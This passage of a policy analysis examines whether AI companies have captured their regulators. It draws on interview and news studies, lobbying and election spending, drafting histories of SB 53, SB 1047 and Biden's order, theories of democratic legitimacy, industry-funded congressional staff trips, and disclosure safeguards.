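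Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet turned their models into successful products, so they had no market to protect. That reason is now out of date, since five developers already earn enough to face the full duties of California's SB 53. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps most newcomers out. This is still a good argument about frontier models, but it doesn't apply to companies that adapt a cheaper model.

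Wei showed the experts a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The most common answers were:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Promoting a company's own safety practices as the model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding research, or lending computing power for it |
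| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
| Status | 7 | Presenting engineers who build AI as the only real experts |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Paying for articles or co-hosting events |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments came up as examples of agenda-setting. One expert thought such announcements in effect determined what regulation would be about. A European policy executive said the most important stage might be the earliest, before anyone has drafted a proposal, because it determines what the draft will look like. A former congressional staffer said companies also use a different tactic, moving an argument into technical details where they have all the data. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

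Two of the experts interviewed separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had been known as a critic of the technology industry. He later joined the start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. His move is a personal link between Mistral and the French government, which opposed rules on foundation models, but it doesn't show that he changed the government's position.

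The number of interviews in which a channel came up does not measure how well it works. Fifteen experts can worry about agenda-setting without knowing of a single law it changed, and the list may have reminded them of channels they would not otherwise have mentioned. The sample was not random. Wei and colleagues chose to study only harmful influence, so they could not have found that companies improve policy on balance. RAND, where Wei was a fellow, ran the study and paid for it with gifts from its supporters. Politico had reported that other RAND staff helped draft Biden's 2023 order, so the institution had taken part in the policymaking its researchers were studying.

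The biggest problem for any test of capture is that experts disagree about what serves the public interest. When asked what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. An expert who cares most about innovation and one who cares most about civil rights could agree on every fact about a bill and still disagree about whether an industry had captured it.

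### Counting patterns in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 patterns that can contribute to capture and looked for them in 100 news articles rather than in interviews. The patterns include lobbying, bribery, the movement of officials into industry, event sponsorship, exaggerating what a technology can do and ignoring existing laws. One pattern, direct involvement in rulemaking without a legal mandate, comes close to describing a company that drafts a bill.

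The study used 25 articles chosen at random from 100 that researchers had collected in a private forum where they discussed capture. The study's other 75 articles were Reuters stories published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. To choose them, the researchers started with more than 24,000 search results, kept only Reuters stories, selected those about AI regulation by their titles, and drew a sample.

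Two people read each article and marked the patterns they saw. At first they chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 articles, agreed on at least one pattern for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, the researchers removed the label for economic pressure on a government from a story about a partnership between Mistral and a German defense company, because they decided that the label should cover only explicit threats. Discussion makes the final labels more consistent, but another pair of readers might have settled on different ones.

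The final count was 249 instances, 79 in the 25 forum articles and 170 in the Reuters stories. Eleven Reuters stories had none. The most common groups were attempts to shape knowledge or public debate, and conduct that avoided or stretched existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy.

The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but 3% of the Reuters stories, and officials moving to or from industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Companies lobby constantly, so the 3% mostly reflects what Reuters considered news around a summit. The average Reuters story had about two patterns in the first two periods and three in early 2025. Companies may have become more aggressive, but the increase could also come from different events or reporting.

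Many of the patterns would not count as capture under the strict test. Lobbying is lawful and sometimes useful. A company that ignores copyright law has broken a rule but has not influenced it, unless officials then agree not to enforce it. In their public summary, Birhane and colleagues use "corporate capture" for cases where rules and public institutions come to serve companies instead of the public. But to count an instance, they required only a report of the conduct, not evidence that any public body had changed what it did.

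The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation. They still conclude that their findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture". The findings do show breadth, in that journalists reported many kinds of conduct, but the researchers had no way to measure depth.

Their results on arguments are more useful for the question of a shared outlook. Nearly half of the articles (49) contained an argument that could justify light regulation. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). In eight articles, governments adopted the industry's framing alongside an argument about competitiveness. This is consistent with cultural capture, but a government can want a competitive AI industry without getting the idea from a company.

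Interviews and news stories are limited as evidence of capture because they can show that companies tried to influence a rule and that people noticed, but not how the rule would have read without the companies' involvement. Journalists also miss much of what happens in private. The nearest substitute for seeing the rule without company influence is a set of dated drafts, like those for SB 1047, but few rules have one.

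### What the disclosure records show

American companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October by the watchdog group POGO. That was 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

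The older technology companies spend more on lobbying, but the frontier start-ups are catching up. The following figures for the first half of 2026 come from a Financial Times count summarized in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

| Company | Federal lobbying, January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to previous years |
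| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Anthropic and OpenAI both spent record amounts on lobbying in the second quarter, at $1.97 million and $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic spent more in that half-year than in all of 2025. Its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects, and met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

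These totals exclude election spending, which is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations by AI developers, executives and investors at more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to the super PAC Public First Action, Earle reported. That is more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together had spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024.

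This money went to opposing sides. Groups linked to Anthropic put about $10 million behind Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in his race for Congress. A group with ties to OpenAI attacked him, and he lost. Anthropic's donations are a large exception to the claim Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit, made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". They also make it harder to say what "the industry" intended, which the strict test requires.

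Other figures measure access. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. Officials who hear mostly from companies may adopt the companies' view of a problem, even if no single meeting has much influence.

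None of these records shows what a company asked for. A lobbying report lists the subject and the bodies contacted, but a company can write "AI safety standards" whether it wants them stronger or weaker. Some of the most effective contacts may cost almost nothing. In May 2026, the investor David Sacks helped stop the signing of Trump's AI order with a phone call, which would not normally appear in any lobbying total.

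### Who gains from the rules

Start-ups and developers of open models tend to worry about rules that only large companies can afford. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Fixed costs are the main reason. A $5 million annual audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. Developers of open models face another difficulty because they cannot recall or monitor copies that people have already downloaded.

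The laws passed so far offer limited support for the charge of regulatory capture. California and New York exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties, so the burden falls mainly on established developers rather than their smaller competitors. The charge fits some proposals better. OpenAI's 2025 proposal for faster federal approval of suppliers with top-ranked models would have helped companies like OpenAI, and the White House's unpublished testing framework favors the developers that helped edit it.

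*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, though large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage. It argues against a central AI regulator because other groups could capture it. AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, health care providers and media companies, and any of them might press a regulator to hold the technology back. Most research on capture in AI omits this possibility because it covers only the AI industry.

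Safety and accountability groups think the greater danger is that companies weaken rules that would bind them. More of the documented changes fit this view. California legislators removed outside audits from SB 53, the EU made discrimination an optional risk in a draft of its code of practice, and Trump shortened the government's access to new models from 90 days to 30. The evidence that industry influenced these changes ranges from good to almost nonexistent. The journalist Timothy Noah took a position between the two groups of critics in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026). He thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

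Companies also accuse one another of regulatory capture, and Wei and colleagues doubt that all of these accusations are sincere. Their examples include statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups. They also cite research on Boston, where accusations that taxi companies had captured their regulators helped justify deregulating the market when ride-hailing companies arrived. A company that opposes a rule can call it capture whether or not the rule protects the public.

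The case for company involvement is that officials need what developers know. Wei and colleagues call some participation inevitable and desirable, because it lets regulators see what companies are building. But *Law Proofing the Future* points out that the companies supplying the expertise have an interest in how officials use it. The former congressional staffer made a similar point about a cryptocurrency hearing, where the company's experts mixed useful information with claims that served its goals.

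Developers sometimes support rules that would cost them money, as Anthropic did with independent audits. The interviewees gave different explanations for this. One thought some companies sincerely want to protect public health and safety. Another thought a company might back regulation when a competitor was doing something unpopular. The former staffer suggested that large companies want their existing practices made into law so that they need to invest little more while their competitors have to catch up. All three explanations could be true of the same company. The last is the easiest to check because, if it is right, a company will support rules that match what it already does and resist those that go further. Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 partly fits this pattern, since the company accepted safety protocols like its own but objected to a new agency that could judge them.

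### Amodei's objection

In his December 2026 post on X, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that critics misapply the concept of regulatory capture to AI. His account of SB 1047 in the same post gives some reason to agree. Most of the largest AI companies fought even the amended bill, whereas Stigler's theory would predict that they would welcome it as a barrier to newcomers.

AI companies' opposition to safety laws is good evidence against the charge that incumbents are plotting to have those laws passed, but it fits the charge of corrosive capture, in which companies work to weaken regulation. Anthropic also opposed parts of SB 1047, and legislators accepted many of its requests. Its own federal bill was weaker than the framework it had published four months earlier.

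Sincerity doesn't settle the question either. Amodei may believe Anthropic's proposals are best for the public, and they may still help Anthropic against its rivals, as Lewis argues. The strict test does include intent, but people who run a company can easily come to believe that its interests match the public's. Outsiders can judge a rule's effect more reliably than its proposer's motives.

Critics have also objected to how much one company expects to decide. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (December 1, 2026), Terry described Amodei as once again asking the government to impose his own proposed regulations on every frontier developer, and said the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". If so, Anthropic has not captured Congress, whatever it hopes to do. Congress has passed none of the 2026 bills on frontier AI, so there is no federal statute to judge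 by its effect on the public. Wei and colleagues similarly warned in 2024 that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate is still going on.

### The strict test on an order and a statute

Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53 are useful cases for the test because the evidence about them is so different. The order shares distinctive wording with a paper written by people from several AI companies and other organizations. No company text is known to be the source of the late changes to SB 53, but those changes made the law less demanding for companies.

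| Part of the test | Biden's order | SB 53: narrower whistleblower protection | SB 53: reporting stolen models only after injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeated public interest | Doubtful, since the order created new duties | Arguable | Likely |
| Industry intent | No good evidence | Companies pressed for limits | Unknown |
| Industry action that caused the change | The paper may have supplied wording, but there is no sign that it weakened the order | Good evidence from a sponsor of the bill | Unknown |
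| Result | Not met | Close to met | No verdict |

The lack of licensing in Biden's order is the best candidate for a defeat of the public interest, but the paper had proposed licensing as an option. The government was therefore less strict than the document it seems to have borrowed from, and it probably lacked the legal power to go further. Even proof that an OpenAI employee wrote the order's phrase about models evading human control through deception would not meet the test for regulatory capture, because the phrase gave the government one more reason to require a developer to report.

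The answer is less clear for someone who thinks the order's main fault was focusing on national security at the expense of civil rights. The paper had a similar focus, so company authors may have helped set the agenda. To call that capture, a critic would need evidence that companies wanted to draw attention away from discrimination and that officials would otherwise have given it more weight. No such evidence is public, and the order dealt with civil rights in other sections.

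SB 53's whistleblower clause comes closest to meeting the test. Governor Newsom's expert group had recommended protecting contractors, which provides a standard of the public interest that neither the companies nor their critics wrote. Legislators then limited the protection to certain employees, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a sponsor of the bill, said that AI companies had pressed for limits. But Gandhi also thought that very broad protection could be unfair to companies, and a sponsor's partial agreement with the change makes it hard to be sure that the public lost.

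For the change on stolen models, the harm from late reporting is easier to see, but nobody has said who asked for the change. New York later adopted the same clause after OpenAI had lobbied the governor to match California's law, though outsiders don't know whether the lobbying is why the state did so.

Defenders of SB 53 can also argue that, since Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, a weaker law he would sign may have served the public better than a stronger one he would veto. On that view, the late changes were weak capture at most. But by Amodei's account, the large companies' opposition was a major reason to expect a veto. The industry still caused a concession if it was needed only because the industry would otherwise have helped kill the bill.

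Carpenter and Moss also expect capture to be consistent or repeated, so a single clause could not prove that the industry had captured California's legislature. Most of the late changes to SB 53 favored companies, but legislators also made the law stricter by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe.

The test is easier to apply to companies that lobby publicly. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 leaves little doubt about what it wanted, and the drafts and Wiener's statement are good evidence that it got some of it. Only the effect on the public is still disputed. If a company had made the same requests by phone, there would be no record of its intent or actions, and the test would be inconclusive.

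## Whether company drafting is legitimate, and rules to govern it

Officials can make a good rule in an unfair way. Suppose Northlake, the imaginary AI company, had given its clause on stolen models to a committee chair in private. The clause might make the public safer, and so not be regulatory capture, but rival developers, security researchers and civil rights groups could still complain that they had no chance to comment. Their complaint is about legitimacy, and improving the clause would not fully answer it.

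### Three standards for a legitimate rule

Political theorists ask why people should obey a law that goes against their interests, even when they could get away with breaking it. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) described two main answers in modern democracies. Government responds to what the people want, which he called input legitimacy, and it solves their common problems, which he called output legitimacy. Both answers assume that government should serve the common good and that institutions must protect that good from self-interested officials and special interests. Scharpf also argued that a policy needs more justification when it harms interests that people care about. By that reasoning, a clause that cancels state protections needs far more justification than a standard form for incident reports.

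In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt added a third standard, throughput legitimacy, for what happens between the public's demands and the final policy. It requires officials to work competently, answer for their decisions, let the public see how they make them, and listen to a wide range of groups. Schmidt distinguished throughput from ordinary political pressure, such as a letter-writing campaign aimed at legislators, which counts as input. A seat in the room where officials draft a rule is part of throughput. Elected legislators passed the EU's AI Act, but the separate workshops for developers raised a throughput problem when experts wrote the code of practice.

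Schmidt thinks good results can partly make up for low participation, and high participation for poor results. A good process makes up for less, since few people will accept a harmful policy just because officials consulted widely. But a corrupt or biased process can discredit even a popular and effective rule. Scharpf also thought that success on one standard could not fully substitute for success on another.

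The standards can also conflict. Consulting as many people as the EU code's drafters did takes time, which can leave a risk unregulated for longer. Scharpf pointed out that each safeguard against abuse tends to give someone another chance to block action. New York's RAISE Act involved a different conflict. Nearly all the letters to legislators supported the stricter bill, but the governor could argue that matching California's law would work better in practice. In an earlier version of her article, Schmidt (2010) was more hopeful that the three standards could reinforce one another. For instance, wide consultation can improve a rule when an outsider notices a mistake that officials and companies missed.

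### Whether it matters who wrote the words

The argument that it doesn't matter who drafts a law starts from the fact that a law gets its authority from the legislators who pass it. Voters can remove a legislator who supports a bad clause, whether a staff lawyer, a professor or a company wrote it. Scharpf considered this electoral accountability crucial for keeping governments focused on the common interest. The clause also has the same legal effect whoever wrote it. Civil rights advocates wrote a model AI bill that legislators copied at least as often as Workday's. Anyone who thinks Workday's authorship made its bill illegitimate needs to explain why the advocates' authorship didn't make theirs illegitimate too.

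This argument works only if officials understand what the clause does, know who wants it, and have a realistic alternative. Scott Wiener met these conditions on SB 1047, since Anthropic made its requests in a public letter and he refused some of them. The German MEP did not meet them, because he had no idea where the wording of his own amendment came from. New York's case is less clear, because the governor's office knew it was copying California but may not have known who had asked California not to require reports of stolen models until someone was hurt.

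Even if an official knows who wrote a clause, the public may not. EU officials had OpenAI's 2022 white paper on the AI Act for about nine months before TIME published it, and by then the European Parliament had approved its version of the law. Anyone can read the law itself, but few readers can tell which companies a technical definition leaves out, and they would look harder at an exemption if they knew that a company likely to benefit had written it. Schmidt treats this kind of openness as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, since someone must also be able to question the officials.

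Disclosure does less to reduce the advantage of writing the first draft. If Northlake supplies a bill with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, legislators may spend weeks debating whether 10²⁵ would be better. They may never consider regulating developers by how much they spend on research, even if everyone knows that Northlake wrote the bill. But any first draft has this effect, even one from a safety group or a legislator's own staff. This is a reason to want several competing drafts rather than to ban company drafts.

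Competing drafts help only if other groups can afford to write them and get officials to read them. A large developer can pay lawyers to turn its ideas into a bill and send executives to explain it, while a small nonprofit may have one policy specialist covering every state. Companies also have more chances to meet legislative staff before anyone starts drafting.

### The staff trip to Austin

In May 2026, ten House aides spent three days visiting technology companies and research laboratories in Austin, Texas. The nonprofit ITI Institute paid for the trip. Its parent organization, the Information Technology Industry Council, represents and lobbies for technology companies. The ITI Institute's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026) lists more than 70 invited staff, whom the institute chose for their work on AI, export controls, energy and related subjects. Those who went included three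 lawyers for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, an adviser to Majority Whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative director for Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI task force.

The aides visited Google, Dell, Amazon, Cisco, AMD and Samsung, among others. All four of Google's listed speakers worked on policy or government affairs. The aides also saw a university supercomputer and robotics laboratory, and a minor league ballpark where staff explained how baseball uses AI. Nobody on the agenda represented a consumer, labor, civil rights or AI safety group.

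A week after the aides returned, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft federal AI bill, which would have blocked many state laws. The trade group praised it and the watchdog group Public Citizen attacked it, according to Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. But there is little evidence that the trip affected the draft. The trip's sponsor invited two of Obernolte's aides, but neither was a confirmed participant, and nobody from Trahan's office was on the invitation list. The two members had been negotiating for months, and the draft's time stamp is only five days after the trip ended. No session on the agenda was about state laws, though participants could have discussed them over dinner. Committee lawyers who went on the trip could still influence the bill later.

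The ITI Institute said the trip was purely educational, with no recreation, and that no other organization had helped pay for it. The House Ethics Committee approved it in advance. Lin (2026), a senior counsel to the Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote on his disclosure form that learning about AI from companies would "inform my work on the Committee's legislative and oversight efforts". His trip cost the sponsor $1,774. At that price, taking ten aides would cost nearly $18,000, not counting the work of organizing it, which a large trade group can easily afford but many of its critics cannot.

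The visits may well have been useful, since someone who has seen how factories make chips may write better export rules. The problem for legitimacy is that the aides heard so little from anyone who might disagree with the companies. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, offered a better mix in its August 2025 course for congressional staff, which included speakers from civil society organizations as well as Silicon Valley leaders.

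Other sponsors run similar tours. The Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit founded by Democratic fundraising consultants, has taken congressional aides to AI companies in several American cities and London. Moore (2026) reports in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* that 12 of its 15 advisers are current or recent corporate lobbyists. The group told the news site Sludge that it "does not engage in advocacy". Shaw (2026) reports in *Democrats' Fundraisers Are Also Running AI's Congressional Access Operation* that the group does not disclose its donors, but Google and Amazon have named it among the groups they fund.

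### Safeguards and what they miss

Some safeguards tell the public who influenced a rule. Others help officials and poorly funded groups do more of the work themselves.

| Safeguard | What it reveals or changes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Who lobbied, on what subjects, and how much they spent | What they asked for |
| EU Transparency Register | Who lobbies EU institutions, and their meetings with senior officials | Draft text, and most lobbying of national governments |
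| Legislative footprint | Who contributed to a particular law | Requests that officials do not record |
| Disclosure of employers and funders | Interests behind a policy paper or event | Who wrote which passage |
| Government experts | Officials can check or write technical text themselves | Pressure on the politicians who make the final decision |
| Funded participation | More groups can afford to take part | Private meetings outside the official process |

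**Lobbying reports.** The US Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist narrowly. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a paid employee counts only after contacting officials more than once and spending at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months. If Northlake's chief executive worked 600 hours in a quarter and spent 90 of them writing a bill and presenting it to members of Congress, that would be 15%, so Northlake would not have to name the chief executive as a lobbyist. The Act also exempts published papers and written answers to an official's request for specific information. A company might argue that the second exemption covers bill text an office had asked for, though a complete bill goes well beyond most such requests.

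Companies that report their lobbying can describe it in very general terms. In early 2026, Microsoft's reported subjects included AI in education, digital trade, cloud computing and copyright, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Compliance is fairly good among lobbyists who file. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), from Congress's Government Accountability Office, checked a sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of all such reports. But about 22% of reports may have failed to properly disclose a lobbyist's previous government job, the detail most relevant to people who move between government and industry. The law does not require the auditors to look for lobbyists who never registered. Congressional officials had referred 12,391 missing reports from 2016 to 2025 to prosecutors, and lobbyists had since filed only about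 46% of them.

*The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20*, a Congressional Research Service report, lists options for Congress that include changing the definition of lobbying and the time threshold. Either change could require more people to register, but neither would necessarily reveal what they wrote. Congress could instead require companies to file any bill text they give to an office. Such a rule would have made Anthropic's 2026 draft public without a leak.

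**Travel rules.** After a lobbying scandal, Congress tightened its rules on sponsored travel in 2007. Organizations that employ lobbyists can generally pay only for one-day trips. A nonprofit with no lobbyists on its staff can pay for longer ones, even if lobbyists sit on its board or speak at its events. In *Lobbyists exploit massive loophole to wine and dine lawmakers, aides*, Navarro, Shannon and colleagues (2024) counted at least 17,000 privately paid House trips since 2012. Nine of the ten largest sponsors had current or former lobbyists in leadership positions. The head of the largest sponsor, the Congressional Institute, defended the lobbyists' role, saying many were former congressional staff who understood what Congress needed.

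The disclosure rules have worked better than the limits. Anyone can see from the Austin forms who went, who spoke and what the trip cost. The forms also show that Shaw's count of a dozen travelers wrongly included an aide to Valerie Foushee who had accepted but did not go. But aides can file up to 15 days after a trip, so the public may learn about it too late to ask for a more balanced agenda. The forms also give little information about who funds the sponsor. The House Ethics Committee's *Travel Regulations* (2023) have a category for money from donors who know that House members or staff may take part in a trip, but this category can leave out donations to a sponsor's general budget.

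Companies that want to meet senior European Commission officials must first join the EU's Transparency Register, where they report their lobbying budgets and the EU laws that interest them. The officials publish these meetings, and Corporate Europe Observatory used the records to show that most of those on AI in 2023 were with industry. Disclosure did not prevent this imbalance. These records also omit some of the most important lobbying on the AI Act, because companies could lobby national governments such as those of France and Germany. Germany has its own register, which includes some of the papers that lobbyists send to officials.

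A legislative footprint is a published record of who contributed to a law. Since late 2023, the European Parliament has required the member in charge of a proposal to attach a list of the outside organizations and people who gave input. The rule came too late for Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act. The rule also lets members name an organization without showing what it proposed, so a company that rewrote a definition can look the same as one that sent a general letter of support.

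A more useful footprint would give the date and text of each proposal and link it to the clause it concerned. For SB 53, it could have shown who asked for the late change on stolen models, which Wiener's staff could not explain. The record would need to accompany the text when another state copied it, or New York's legislators would still not know where the clause came from. Officials would also have to write down requests made by phone, or companies could use calls to avoid leaving a record. Keeping these records would add work for legislative offices, which have few staff.

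Legislators might resist disclosure for their own reasons. Axios reports that Democratic state legislators use a private Signal group to share and edit AI bill language and discuss industry pressure. The group helps them rely less on companies, but outsiders cannot see its drafts either. A reasonable compromise would let legislators discuss ideas privately but require them to disclose text from outside government.

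"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) listed its authors' employers but did not identify who had written which passage. The public learned even less about RAND's role in Biden's executive order. If the White House had to name an order's outside drafters and their major funders, readers could consider those interests while officials were still carrying it out.

**Government experts.** Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, but it stopped funding the office in 1995. For SB 53, California had a report from the governor's expert group, which the public could compare with the companies' requests. Legislators still removed the outside audits that the group had recommended. Experts can make a bad change easier to notice, but they cannot stop elected officials from making it.

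**Funded participation.** Governments can also pay for other groups to take part. California's utility regulator can order a utility to cover a consumer group's costs if the group made a substantial contribution to a decision. An AI agency could do the same for groups that comment on its rules, using a fee on large developers. But groups in California usually have to do the work before they know whether they will be paid, which is difficult for those with the least money. The agency would also have to decide whose contribution was substantial, and it might favor groups that agreed with it. Paying for formal comments would not help much with bills that companies discuss privately with congressional offices, where other groups have no official process to join.
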